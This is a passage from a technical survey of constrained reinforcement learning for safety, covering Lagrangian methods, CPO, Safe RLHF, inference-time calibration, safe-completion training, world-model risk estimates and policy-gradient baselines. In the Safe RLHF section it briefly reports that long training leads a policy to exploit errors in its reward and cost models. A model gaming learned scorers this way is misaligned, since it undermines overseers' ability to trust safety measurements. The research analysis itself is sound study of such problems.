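If λ stays bounded, the average excess shrinks towards zero or below as T grows. The inequality doesn't guarantee this for any individual policy in the sequence, including the last. To get the guarantee, a developer would have to save all the policies and pick one at random for each run. Averaging the networks' weights would produce a different policy, which the guarantee doesn't cover. In practice developers deploy a single checkpoint, so they have to measure its risk separately.

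### Constrained Policy Optimization

A multiplier that is adjusted only after violations allows some to occur during training. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO) instead imposes the limit on every update, which matters when a robot is learning on real equipment.

The method needs to predict the cost of a new policy π from data that the current policy π_k produced. An exact identity relates the two:

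J_C(π) − J_C(π_k) = E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ),

where A_C is the cost advantage under π_k, the actions come from π, and the states come from the places that π visits. Nobody has data on those states yet. CPO therefore uses the states that π_k visits, weighted by the discounted share of time it spends in each. The result is a surrogate cost. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), a newer method that builds on CPO, describes such surrogates as first-order approximations. Their value and gradient are exact at π_k, and they become less reliable as the policy moves away.

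Each CPO update looks for the policy π that maximises the mean reward advantage subject to two conditions:

J_C(π_k) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

average KL(π ‖ π_k) ≤ δ.

The second condition defines the trust region, the set of policies close enough to π_k for the surrogate to be useful, and δ is its size. This KL divergence is measured relative to π_k, the policy before the update, which changes throughout training, unlike the fixed reference policy π_ref.

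If the update solves this problem, the new policy's true cost satisfies

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ m_C / (1 − γ)².

Here d is the limit, δ is the size of the trust region, and γ is the discount factor. The term m_C is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the old policy's cost advantage A_C averaged over the new policy's actions. The excess doesn't accumulate across updates, because each update starts from a new measurement of J_C(π_k).

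For long tasks, the bound is too loose to be informative. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and m_C = 0.1, it allows an excess of 140, but if the cost is at most 1 per step, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100. The paper also derives an update that would keep the cost within the limit with no excess, but its steps are so small when γ is close to 1 that the paper uses the trust region instead. The practical algorithm approximates the trust-region update, so even the loose bound applies only approximately.

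In the one-step formulation for language models, γ can be 0, which makes the excess in the bound disappear. The policy doesn't influence which prompts arrive, so using the old policy's states causes no error. The remaining errors come from estimating the averages with samples and from solving the update approximately.

### What the multiplier does to a language model

With the usual KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the best policy for a given multiplier has an explicit formula. For one prompt x, the objective is

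Σ_y π(y | x) ( r(x, y) − λc(x, y) ) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Define a new distribution by reweighting the reference:

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( (r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_λ).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore π_λ itself, or in short

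π ∝ π_ref · exp( (r − λc) / β ).

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and β = 1. The model can refuse (reference probability 0.5, reward 0, cost 0), give a careful answer (0.4, reward 1, cost 0) or give a harmful answer (0.1, reward 2, cost 1). With λ = 0, the weights are 0.5, 0.4e ≈ 1.09 and 0.1e² ≈ 0.74. Dividing by their sum, 2.33, gives the harmful answer a probability of about 32%. The next table shows the effect of raising λ.

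| Policy | Refusal | Careful answer | Harmful answer | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.60 |
| λ = 0 | 21.5% | 46.7% | 31.8% | 1.10 |
| λ = 1.43 | 28.3% | 61.7% | 10.0% | 0.82 |
| λ = 3 | 30.8% | 66.9% | 2.3% | 0.71 |
| λ = 5.04 | 31.4% | 68.3% | 0.3% | 0.69 |
| λ = 10 | 31.5% | 68.5% | 0.002% | 0.69 |

At λ ≈ 1.43, the policy is exactly as risky as the reference but gets more reward, because probability has moved from refusals to careful answers. This policy is the solution under a relative constraint with ε = 0.

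No finite λ reduces the harmful answer's probability to zero, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive. Any response that the reference policy can produce therefore remains possible after training.

All prompts share the same multiplier. Suppose the reward model scores the harmful answer at 5 instead of 2 on 1% of prompts, and nothing else changes. A multiplier of about 1.50 then keeps the overall risk at 10%, but the harmful answer has a probability of 68% on those prompts and 9.4% on the rest.

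With this formula, the policy also changes smoothly with the multiplier λ, without the jumps seen in the toy problem. A multiplier close to the right value therefore produces a policy whose expected risk is close to the limit, provided the network can represent π_λ and training finds it.

### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues applied this approach to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) normally trains one reward model on people's overall preferences between responses. In their method, Safe RLHF, people rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The method then trains a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings.

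A ranking shows which of two responses is worse, but not whether either is acceptable. The annotators therefore also labelled each response as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and unsafe otherwise. The cost model learns from both the rankings and the labels, and gives unsafe responses a positive score and safe ones a negative score. Without the labels, the scores of safe and unsafe responses overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. Annotators also agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5% of the time) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%).

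Dai and colleagues, and later Du and colleagues, limited the mean cost because a limit on every response was too hard to enforce. Dai and colleagues set the limit at 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two, and updated λ from a moving average of the cost scores. A mean of −3 allows frequent harm, since the mean is −3 if 80% of responses score −5 and 20% score +5. Rectified costs replace negative scores with zero, so safe responses can't offset harmful ones.

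The experiments started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. In each of three rounds, researchers collected new responses and annotations, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the policy. Before the second and third rounds, they attacked the latest model and added the successful prompts to the training set. On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that human annotators considered harmful fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% for the final model. Human ratings of helpfulness also rose.

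The constraint's contribution to this improvement is unclear, because the new annotations and the attack prompts probably helped too. The evaluation set also included a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks, so it partly resembled the training data. A comparison with fixed penalties on the first round's data provides more direct evidence. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, and none achieved as good a balance as the adaptive multiplier. In theory, a fixed penalty with the right weight has the same optimum as the constraint, so the result suggests either that the right weight is hard to guess or that changing the weight during training helps.

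Their implementation also differs slightly from the formula for π_λ. It includes the KL penalty in both the reward and the cost and divides the total by 1 + λ, so the best policy becomes

π ∝ π_ref · exp( (r − λc) / (β(1 + λ)) ).

As λ grows, the exponent approaches −c/β instead of falling without limit. In the three-response example with β = 1, the harmful answer's probability could not fall below 3.9%. Dai and colleagues used β = 0.1. At that value, one unit of cost can still reduce a response's weight by a factor of about 22,000, so this lower bound was probably unimportant in their experiments.

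The cost model's accuracy matters more. The model classified 95.6% of test responses correctly in the first round, but only 84.5% and 85.9% in the next two. Dai and colleagues also warn that long training against the same reward and cost models leads the policy to exploit their errors. They compared checkpoints from each run and chose one that had trained enough but had not started exploiting those errors.

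### Finding the multiplier in advance

Samples from the reference are enough to estimate which multiplier λ will meet the limit, because the best policy is a reweighted version of the reference. One-shot alignment estimates λ first, then trains the model once with λ fixed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, describe it as a way to avoid alternating updates, which may fail to converge.

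The one-shot approach calculates λ for an ideal policy that a network may not be able to represent, so Zhang and colleagues repeat the process. They train the model on the current combined score, measure how its safety compares with the reference model's, adjust λ and train again. Their constraint requires the average safety score to exceed the reference model's by a chosen amount. They prove that the error in the optimal value is proportional to the network's worst error in representing a policy, and that the error in λ is at most proportional to the square root of that representation error. On a public dataset from the Safe RLHF project, the repeated version met its constraints better than the one-shot version, but it requires another round of training each time λ changes.

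Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the model's weights unchanged. Their method, LARA, has four steps:

1. Draw several responses from the frozen model to each of a small set of calibration prompts, and score them for reward and cost.
2. For a candidate λ, reweight the responses by exp( (r − λc)/β ) to estimate the expected cost of π_λ.
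3. Search for the λ at which this estimate equals the limit.
4. When a user sends a prompt, choose the response using the combined score r − λc.

The search is simple because the expected cost never rises as λ increases. It falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost within each prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. In the three-response example at λ = 1.43, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so raising λ by 0.1 lowers the risk by about 0.9 percentage points.

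Chittepu and colleagues also bound the error in the estimated λ, but making that bound small would require an unrealistic amount of data. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, β is 1, and the search covers λ from 0 to 2, one term in the bound falls below 0.1 only with about 670 billion responses per prompt.

For the last step, they recommend best-of-N sampling, where the model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest combined score. They regard this as the case their theory covers, although choosing the best of N responses isn't the same as sampling from π_λ. In the three-response example with λ = 1.43, the careful answer scores highest, then the harmful answer, then the refusal. With N = 4, the system returns a harmful answer when the four samples include at least one harmful answer and no careful one, which has a probability of 0.6⁴ − 0.5⁴ ≈ 6.7%, not the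 intended 10%. If λ were just below 1, the harmful answer would score highest, and its probability would jump to 34%. With many possible responses, the risk changes less abruptly, but it still has to be measured for the chosen N.

In experiments on two models with 3 billion parameters, the calibrated λ lay at the boundary. Smaller values led to costs above the limit, and larger values met the limit but reduced helpfulness more. Best-of-N with LARA was the best of the methods that leave the weights unchanged, but Safe RLHF achieved a better balance between helpfulness and cost.

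These results depended on the evaluator. The Safe RLHF project's reward and cost models showed a strong effect of λ, but GPT-4o-mini rated the responses about equally helpful and harmless whether λ was zero, calibrated or too high. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini mixes up the two qualities, since its ratings of them correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models. This is plausible, but the Safe RLHF models and LARA's own cost model came from closely related data, so they may share the errors that the method exploits.

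### Confidence that the mean is below the limit

All of these methods estimate the expected cost from a sample, so a policy can appear to meet the limit by luck. High-confidence constraints deal with this uncertainty. HC-RLHF (2025), which Chittepu and colleagues describe in their review of earlier work, replaces the limit on expected cost with a high-confidence safety guarantee. Such a guarantee usually has the form

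Pr( J_C(π) ≤ d ) ≥ 1 − κ,

where κ is the accepted probability of error, for example 5%. The probability refers to the random data from which the procedure selects and tests a policy. If the procedure cannot establish that any policy is safe enough, it has to be able to return none, or keep the reference policy.

A simple way to provide this guarantee is to test the finished policy on prompts not used in training, and accept it only if an upper confidence bound on its risk is below the limit. Under a limit of 0.3%, a policy with no failures must be tested on at least 998 prompts to pass with 95% confidence. A policy that fails on 10 of 10,000 prompts has an upper bound of about 0.17%, so it also passes.

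The test measures average risk across all prompts, so an assistant can pass it and still fail often on rare ones. Suppose a new version never fails on ordinary prompts but fails on 10% of the rare ones, which make up 1% of all prompts. Its expected risk is 0.1%, so it will typically have about 10 failures in the test and pass easily. The 95% refers to the reliability of the test, and doesn't mean that 95% of responses are safe or that every kind of prompt is within the limit.

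The guarantee also depends on how many policies developers test. If they test 20 policies whose risk is just over the limit and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. They need to either test only one candidate or use a new test set and a stricter threshold for repeated attempts. If a cost model provides the test labels, the confidence applies to the risk that the cost model measures.

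### Safe-completion training

OpenAI (2025) describes GPT-5's training in the language of constrained optimisation. Earlier models learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it. GPT-5's system card, which describes the model's capabilities and safety tests, instead presents safe-completions as a way to maximise helpfulness subject to the constraints of OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* likewise refers to a "safety constraint" and "helpfulness maximization". OpenAI intends the approach especially for dual-use requests, such as a question about igniting fireworks, which may come from a display technician or from someone building a bomb.

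The reward rule in the technical paper has no explicit constraint. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give each response a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and use their product:

reward = h × s.

A response with a severe violation has s = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is, while a minor violation gives an intermediate s and reduces the reward. A refusal that explains the risk and suggests a safe alternative can also score well, because indirect help counts as helpfulness.

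The rule contains no limit d and no multiplier that rises when violations become too common. A violation forfeits only the reward that the response would otherwise have earned, which is never more than 1. Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness of 1 and a 10% chance of being a severe violation, while a cautious answer has a helpfulness of 0.8 and is certainly safe. Their expected rewards are 0.9 and 0.8, so training favours the riskier answer. In a Lagrangian method, λ would keep rising until the mean cost met the limit. The product also gives a useless safe answer the same reward as a severe violation, 0.

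To test whether the rule leads to safe behaviour, Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in whether they received safe-completion or refusal training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, safe-completion training improved safety for dual-use prompts and left it about the same for benign and malicious ones, apart from a small decline on malicious requests for help with illegal acts. In a separate test with 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, human reviewers considered 90% of responses safe after safe-completion training and 87% after refusal training. They found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's response more helpful in 30%.

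The remaining failures also tended to be less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for o3, an earlier model with refusal training. These two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence for the training method. Even in that comparison, reviewers considered about one response in ten unsafe, and the reward rule sets no maximum for that rate.

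## How does a model of the environment help to estimate risk?

Every method for enforcing a limit on expected cost relies on an estimate of that cost. If the estimate is too low, the Lagrange multiplier falls while the policy is still over the limit. Rare violations make such errors likely. If a robot has an accident in one run out of 1,000, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 1,000 runs contains no accidents, which makes the estimated cost zero.

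An environment model describes how the environment responds to actions. With one, a developer can calculate or simulate a policy's consequences instead of waiting for real accidents.

### Samples, critics and models

The simplest way to estimate the cost value V_C(s) is to run the policy from state s many times and average the discounted costs of the runs. This estimate is correct on average, but it needs many runs, and every violation in them happens in the real environment.

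A critic is a network that learns to predict V_C(s). After a step from s to s′ with cost c, training moves the prediction for s towards c + γV_C(s′). The critic can therefore learn from single steps and apply what it learns to similar states. However, its targets contain its own predictions, so an error in the prediction for one state spreads to the predictions for states that lead to it.

These errors tend to make the policy look too safe. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, trace this to the way training picks actions with low estimated costs. Suppose two actions both have a true cost value of 0.3, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The lower of the two estimates is 0.2 three quarters of the time and 0.4 otherwise, so it averages 0.25. In their experiments,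 the critics of two constrained methods, including CPO, consistently underestimated the cost compared with averages over 1,000 episodes.

Errors of this kind matter less for reward because, as *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out, a reward critic only has to rank the actions correctly. Training compares the cost critic's estimates with a fixed limit, so their absolute values have to be accurate.

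A model of the environment predicts the next state and the cost of a step, and the developer derives the cost value from those predictions. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that a model can evaluate policies other than the one that collected the data, whereas a critic estimates values for a particular policy. For a language model that only writes text, the transitions are already known, so the quality of the critic matters more.

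### The exact solution for a known model

If the model is correct and the states are few enough to list, no sampling is necessary. Let c_π be the vector of expected costs per step in each state under the policy, and let P_π be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another. The cost value of a state is its immediate expected cost plus the discounted value of the next state:

V_C = c_π + γP_π V_C

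Moving the last term to the left and inverting the matrix gives

V_C = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ c_π,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, so it counts the expected discounted visits to each state.

Suppose a robot repeats one task, and each step has a 0.01 probability of a violation that costs 1 and ends the run. The discount factor is 0.99. There are two states, "running" and "ended", with

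c_π = (0.01, 0) and P_π = [ 0.99 0.01 ; 0 1 ].

The cost value of the ended state is 0, so the running state's value is

V_C = 0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 0.01 / 0.0199 ≈ 0.50.

Now suppose the limit is 0.47 and the developer has to learn the violation probability from 1,000 recorded steps. These steps contain 10 violations on average. If they happen to contain 8, the learned probability is 0.008 and the estimated cost value is

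0.008 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.992) ≈ 0.45.

The policy appears to meet the limit when it does not. This is not unusual, since 1,000 steps contain 8 or fewer violations by chance about a third of the time.

The model saves little data in this example. About 320 sampled runs, each ending in a violation, would reduce the standard error to half the gap between 0.50 and 0.47. Using the same runs to learn the violation probability and then calculating the cost value from it makes the standard error only about 13% smaller. The model helps more in tasks with many states, where different runs can provide information about the same state, and when the policy changes after the data are collected.

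Discounting also understates this robot's long-run risk. The chance of avoiding a violation for n steps is 0.99ⁿ, so a violation will eventually occur, and without discounting the cost value would be 1 for either violation probability. The discounted value of 0.50 is the chance that a violation comes first if the run also has a 1% chance of ending harmlessly after each safe step. If the robot keeps working, the chance of a violation is 63% within 100 steps and 95% within 300.

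### How model errors turn into value errors

The simulation lemma bounds the error in a value when the model is wrong. For costs between 0 and 1, let ε_c be the model's largest error in the expected cost of a step. Let ε_P be its largest error in next-state probabilities, added up over all possible next states. The bound, as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it, is

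|V_C − V̂_C| ≤ ε_c / (1 − γ) + γε_P / ( 2(1 − γ)² ),

where V̂_C is the value under the learned model. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that count. An error in the cost of a step grows in proportion to the horizon, but an error in the transitions grows with its square, because a wrong next state can affect every later cost.

For the robot, ε_c is 0.002. The probabilities of continuing and of ending are each off by 0.002, so ε_P is 0.004. The bound on the error is then 0.2 + 19.8 = 20. The actual error is about 0.06, and the cost value can never exceed 1.

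The difference arises partly because the lemma allows for an environment with a cost of 1 at every step forever, a total of 100. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) writes the bound in terms of the maximum value, and using the robot's true maximum of 1 reduces the bound to about 0.40. The rest of the difference arises because the lemma adds the two errors, although here they partly cancel. Underestimating the violation probability lowers the estimated cost of each step but increases the estimated length of the run.

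Lobel and Parr improve the bound by correcting how it counts transition errors. The original lemma treats the model as misplacing a further ε_P of probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than all the probability there is. Their version is

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_c) / ( 1 − γ(1 − ε_P/2) ).

For the robot's errors, the bound is 16.7. No smaller bound holds for every environment, because there is a pair of two-state environments that differ by exactly this amount. A developer who wants a useful figure therefore needs to know more about the environment than the size of the model's errors.

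A known, short horizon helps. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) considers outcomes between 0 and 1 after H simulated steps and bounds the error by

ε_eval + min(1, Hε_sim),

where ε_eval is the error in scoring the final outcome and ε_sim is the model's error per step. If the outcome is whether the robot has had a violation within 100 steps, ε_sim is 0.002 and the bound is 20 percentage points. The true probability is 63.4% and the model's is 55.2%, an error of 8.2 points.

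Model errors also have less effect when the environment and the policy dampen them. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) analyses deterministic environments in which a small difference between two states is multiplied by at most L per step. Its bound on the effect of transition errors includes the factor 1/(1 − γL) and applies only if γL is below 1. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 100 for L = 1 but only about 2 for L = 0.5.

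The lemma also requires the largest error over all states and actions, which Luo and colleagues consider hard to measure in practice. They give a version that uses the average error over the recorded data, but it adds a penalty for any difference between the policy being evaluated and the policy that collected the data. With γ = 0.99, a KL divergence of 0.0001 between the two policies in every state adds 283 to the bound, when the largest possible value is 100. Luo and colleagues say some methods limit compounding errors by simulating fewer than 10 steps at a time.

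### Pessimism about model error

A developer can restore a safety margin by using the highest cost value that is still compatible with the data. For the robot, the developer replaces the estimated violation probability with an upper confidence bound. The next table shows the 95% bounds for the robot's policy and for a safer policy with a violation probability of 0.006. The limit is again 0.47.

| True violation probability | Data | True cost value | Ordinary estimate | Pessimistic estimate |
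|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 8 violations in 1,000 steps | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 0.006 | 6 violations in 1,000 steps | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| 0.006 | 60 violations in 10,000 steps | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

With pessimism, the developer correctly rejects the unsafe policy, but after 1,000 steps also rejects the safe one. If the safe policy earns more than the alternatives, the developer loses that extra reward until there is more data.

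*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) builds this idea into a method called SOOPER, which keeps a set of plausible models and defines the pessimistic cost value as the maximum over that set. Finding the worst model takes too much computation, so SOOPER uses one central model and adds a penalty to each step's cost in proportion to the model's uncertainty at that step. Wendl and colleagues prove that the resulting cost value is an upper bound on the pessimistic value. In their theory, the penalty includes the factor γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 at γ = 0.99, so even slight uncertainty can use up much of the budget.

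SOOPER also needs a cautious policy that is already safe under every initially plausible model. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the learned policy's action and then following the cautious policy. If the total is below the limit, the learned policy acts. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over. With high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. The proof assumes that the true environment is in the set of plausible models and that small changes in state or action have limited effects.

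The margin can go into the limit instead of the estimate. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) sets the training limit to d − Δ when the final policy's cost must not exceed d, and to d + τ when small violations are acceptable. The paper also reviews an earlier method whose bound on lost reward during learning is proportional to 1/(d − c_0), where c_0 is the cost of a known safe policy.

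A common approach with critics is to train several and use their mean estimate plus a multiple of their standard deviation. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this to correct severe underestimation in an existing Lagrangian method. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov compared three ways of combining such estimates into training targets. Taking the maximum, the most cautious option, made the policies worse, while taking the minimum led to dangerous violations. They chose the average, which gives up the deliberate safety margin.

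### SafeDojo: safety training in imagined video

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies a learned environment model to robots that follow instructions such as "put the bowl on the plate". The aim is to complete the task without touching an obstacle. The policy is a vision-language-action model, which takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. The environment model, or world model, is a video generator with 14 billion parameters that predicts what the camera will show after the robot moves.

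The training data come from a simulator. For each group of four tasks, the researchers used 1,500 recorded attempts, half of which contained a collision. The policy then trains entirely in imagined video:

1. From one image and instruction, the policy tries the task 16 times. It proposes eight movements at a time, and the world model predicts the next eight frames.
2. A success classifier scores every frame, and the average is the attempt's reward.
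3. A small network called the safety head estimates the probability of contact at each movement. The attempt's cost is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities.
4. Within the group of 16 attempts, the method subtracts the mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. It does the same for the costs separately.
5. As in PPO-Lagrangian, the policy trains on a combined advantage, here A = A_r − λA_c, where A_r and A_c are the normalised reward and cost.
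6. The multiplier changes to max( 0, λ + 0.05(mean cost − 0.2) ), where 0.2 is the limit.

Separate normalisation prevents the signal with the wider numerical range from dominating. It also changes what λ means, because the penalty then depends on how an attempt's cost compares with others in its group. If half the attempts have a cost of 0.01 and half have a cost of 0.02, their normalised costs are −1 and +1, the same as for costs of 0.1 and 0.9. The actual level of risk therefore affects training only through λ.

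The table below compares the method with three of the six others tested, all built on the same policy. One is the starting policy, trained only to imitate collision-free demonstrations. SafeVLA applies a cost constraint without a world model, and WMPO uses a world model without a constraint. Level I places obstacles near the target object. Level II places them further away, along the arm's path, and no method trained on it. Safe success means completing the task without any collision.

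| Method | Task success, Level I | Safe success, Level I | Safe success, Level II | Safe success, real robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 52.1% | 39.0% | 43.4% | 10% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 49.5% | 36% |
| WMPO | 60.6% | 44.9% | 46.1% | 18% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 49.6% | 70% |

The improvement on Level I is substantial, but SafeDojo and SafeVLA are effectively tied on Level II. The real-robot result is encouraging, though it rests on only 50 attempts per method. SafeDojo also needed fewer unsafe examples, using 750 collision recordings per group of tasks, while one SafeVLA policy made 4,282 unsafe attempts during training. Collecting the training data didn't require any real robot to collide with anything.

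On the longest Level I tasks, which require two placements in a row, SafeDojo's safe success rate was 34%, the same as the starting policy's. This fits the theory that model errors accumulate over long simulations, and the paper lists such errors as a limitation.

### What SafeDojo's constraint controls

The limit of 0.2 applies to a substitute for the expected number of collisions. If the safety head assigns contact a probability of 1 at three steps and 0 at all others, the attempt's cost is 3/16, or about 0.19. A policy could therefore touch the obstacle in every attempt and still meet the limit. In the Level I tests, about 27% of SafeDojo's attempts included a collision. According to the paper, meeting the limit in imagination doesn't establish that the robot meets the original constraint in use.

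The safety head's test results don't establish that its probabilities are accurate, because they measure only how it ranks movements. Given one movement with contact and one without, it assigned the higher probability to the one with contact in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the group of tasks. Halving every predicted probability would leave these results unchanged but halve the estimated cost. The training data may also distort the probabilities, because half of the recorded attempts contained collisions, and the collision rate under the new policy may be different.

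It is also unclear how much the adjustable multiplier contributed. In tests on a single task, removing the safety head lowered safe success from 48% to 38%, so the cost signal helps. Removing the multiplier's updates lowered it only to 46%. Training lasted just 20 to 100 updates, and safe success depended heavily on the starting value of λ. It was 38% for 0.1, 58% for 0.2 and 26% for 0.6. At the selected checkpoint, the mean predicted cost was 0.101, well below the limit. At that cost, λ would fall from 0.2 to zero in about 40 updates. The result may therefore be due more to a well-chosen initial penalty than to the constraint.

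### Planning with a world model

Constrained reinforcement learning methods used world models before SafeDojo. LAMBDA (2022) trained policies with Bayesian world models, which represent uncertainty about the environment. SafeDreamer (2024) added planning, in which the system compares simulated action sequences before it acts.

SPOWL, a method by Latyshev and colleagues, combines planning with a trained policy. It simulates only three steps and uses critics to estimate what happens afterwards, so model errors accumulate less. The robot takes the planned action only if the critics estimate that it is at least as good as the policy's action on both reward and cost. SafeDojo, in contrast, uses its world model only for training, so the robot doesn't have to generate video while it works.

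On a simulated navigation task, SPOWL earned a reward of 26.9 per episode with a safety cost of 1.5, while SafeDreamer earned 12.0 with a cost of 10.3. A planner without safety constraints earned 27.5 with a cost of 52.3. On a harder version of the task, SPOWL earned more than SafeDreamer (13.7 against 5.2), but its cost was 4.8 and SafeDreamer's was zero. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that SPOWL may violate safety limits early in training, before the model and critics have learned enough.

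### Where better estimates stop helping

A perfect model would make the limit on expected cost more accurate, but not stricter. The robot's policy, with a true cost value of 0.50, would meet a limit of 0.51, but a violation would still be certain if the robot kept running. Likewise, knowing that the assistant's expected risk is exactly 0.298% would not reduce its 10% failure rate on rare prompts.

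Learned models are also least reliable where data are scarce, as they often are for dangerous situations. If the data include 100 visits to a state where the chance of a violation is 0.01 per visit, there is a 37% chance that they show no violations there. A model that only counts outcomes would then treat the state as safe. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-SAFE*, describe the same difficulty in autonomous driving, where recorded data contain few unusual situations and few safety signals. They use a vision-language model to rate the danger in each recorded scene, which adds useful warnings even when no crash occurs, provided the ratings are right.

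Training can make errors in the risk estimate worse because it searches for policies that look good in the model, which favours those whose cost the model underestimates. Pessimism, which means raising the estimated cost where the model is uncertain, helps if that uncertainty is large wherever the model's predictions are poor. But networks trained on the same incomplete data may agree on a wrong answer, which makes the uncertainty look small. Even a sound confidence set describes uncertainty about one fixed environment. If the environment may change after training, the constraints need to be robust, meaning that they hold across a set of environments.

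## What information can improve a language model's value estimates?

Training a language model involves estimating how good or harmful its responses will be, even if the model only writes text and therefore needs no environment model. Training algorithms use these estimates mainly as a baseline, which they subtract from a response's actual score. In 2026, several research groups improved these baselines with information from the policy's internal activations, its past successes and failures, or answers that the policy cannot see.

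### How a baseline works

Policy-gradient methods sample a response y to a prompt x and then change the policy's parameters in the direction r(x, y) ∇ ln π(y | x). The term ∇ ln π(y | x) is the direction that makes the response more probable, and the reward sets the size of the step. With a baseline b, the update becomes (r(x, y) − b) ∇ ln π(y | x). Subtracting b doesn't change the mean update, because

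E[ b ∇ ln π(y | x) ] = b Σ_y π(y | x) ∇π(y | x) / π(y | x)

= b ∇ Σ_y π(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0.

The baseline can move outside the sum only if it is the same for every response y. It may therefore depend on the prompt, or on anything else that is independent of the response given the prompt.

Suppose a policy has two possible responses, a correct one with reward 1 and a wrong one with reward 0, each with probability 0.5. If the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of the correct response, ∇ ln π is 0.5 for the correct response and −0.5 for the wrong one.

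| Baseline | Update after correct response | Update after wrong response | Mean update | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| The response's own reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every fixed baseline gives the same mean update. A baseline of 0.5, the policy's expected reward, removes the noise, while 1.5 makes the updates noisier than no baseline. In the last row, the baseline depends on the response, so every update is zero.

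The expected reward isn't always the best baseline. For example, if the correct response has a probability of 0.9, the standard deviation of the gradient estimate is 0.24 with the expected reward as the baseline and 0.03 with no baseline. The expected reward is still the standard choice, and *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes it as near-optimal for reducing variance.

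### Averages over a group of responses

PPO gets its baseline from a critic that is usually as large as the policy, which roughly doubles the resources needed for training. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces the critic with the mean reward of K responses sampled for the same prompt, much as SafeDojo compares 16 imagined attempts at the same task.

The group mean includes the reward of the response under evaluation, so it isn't strictly a valid baseline. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) shows that this does little harm. In a group of K responses, the advantage is (K − 1)/K times what it would be with a leave-one-out mean, which averages only the other K − 1 rewards. This factor is the same for every response, so it changes only the step size. The original GRPO also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which varies between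 prompts.

An accurate group average requires many responses. If the policy solves a prompt half of the time, the leave-one-out mean from eight responses has a standard error of 0.19. Sixteen responses reduce it to 0.13, but a batch of the same size then covers half as many prompts. Choi and colleagues derive what this costs. With B responses in total and m responses per prompt, the covariance of the batch's gradient is

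Σ_within / B + m Σ_between / B,

where Σ_within describes the variation among responses to the same prompt and Σ_between describes the variation between prompts. Raising m from 1 to 8 multiplies the second term by eight. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, Choi and colleagues used the same fixed baselines for both values of m. The estimated gradient variance was higher with eight responses per prompt at every training step, and the gap was larger when the prompts came from several domains.

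Sampling responses in groups is particularly wasteful when the score records a rare violation. On the assistant's ordinary prompts, where 0.2% of responses contain a violation, 98.4% of groups of eight contain none. Every response in such a group has the same score as the group mean, so the policy learns nothing about safety from it.

### When a critic learns only the average

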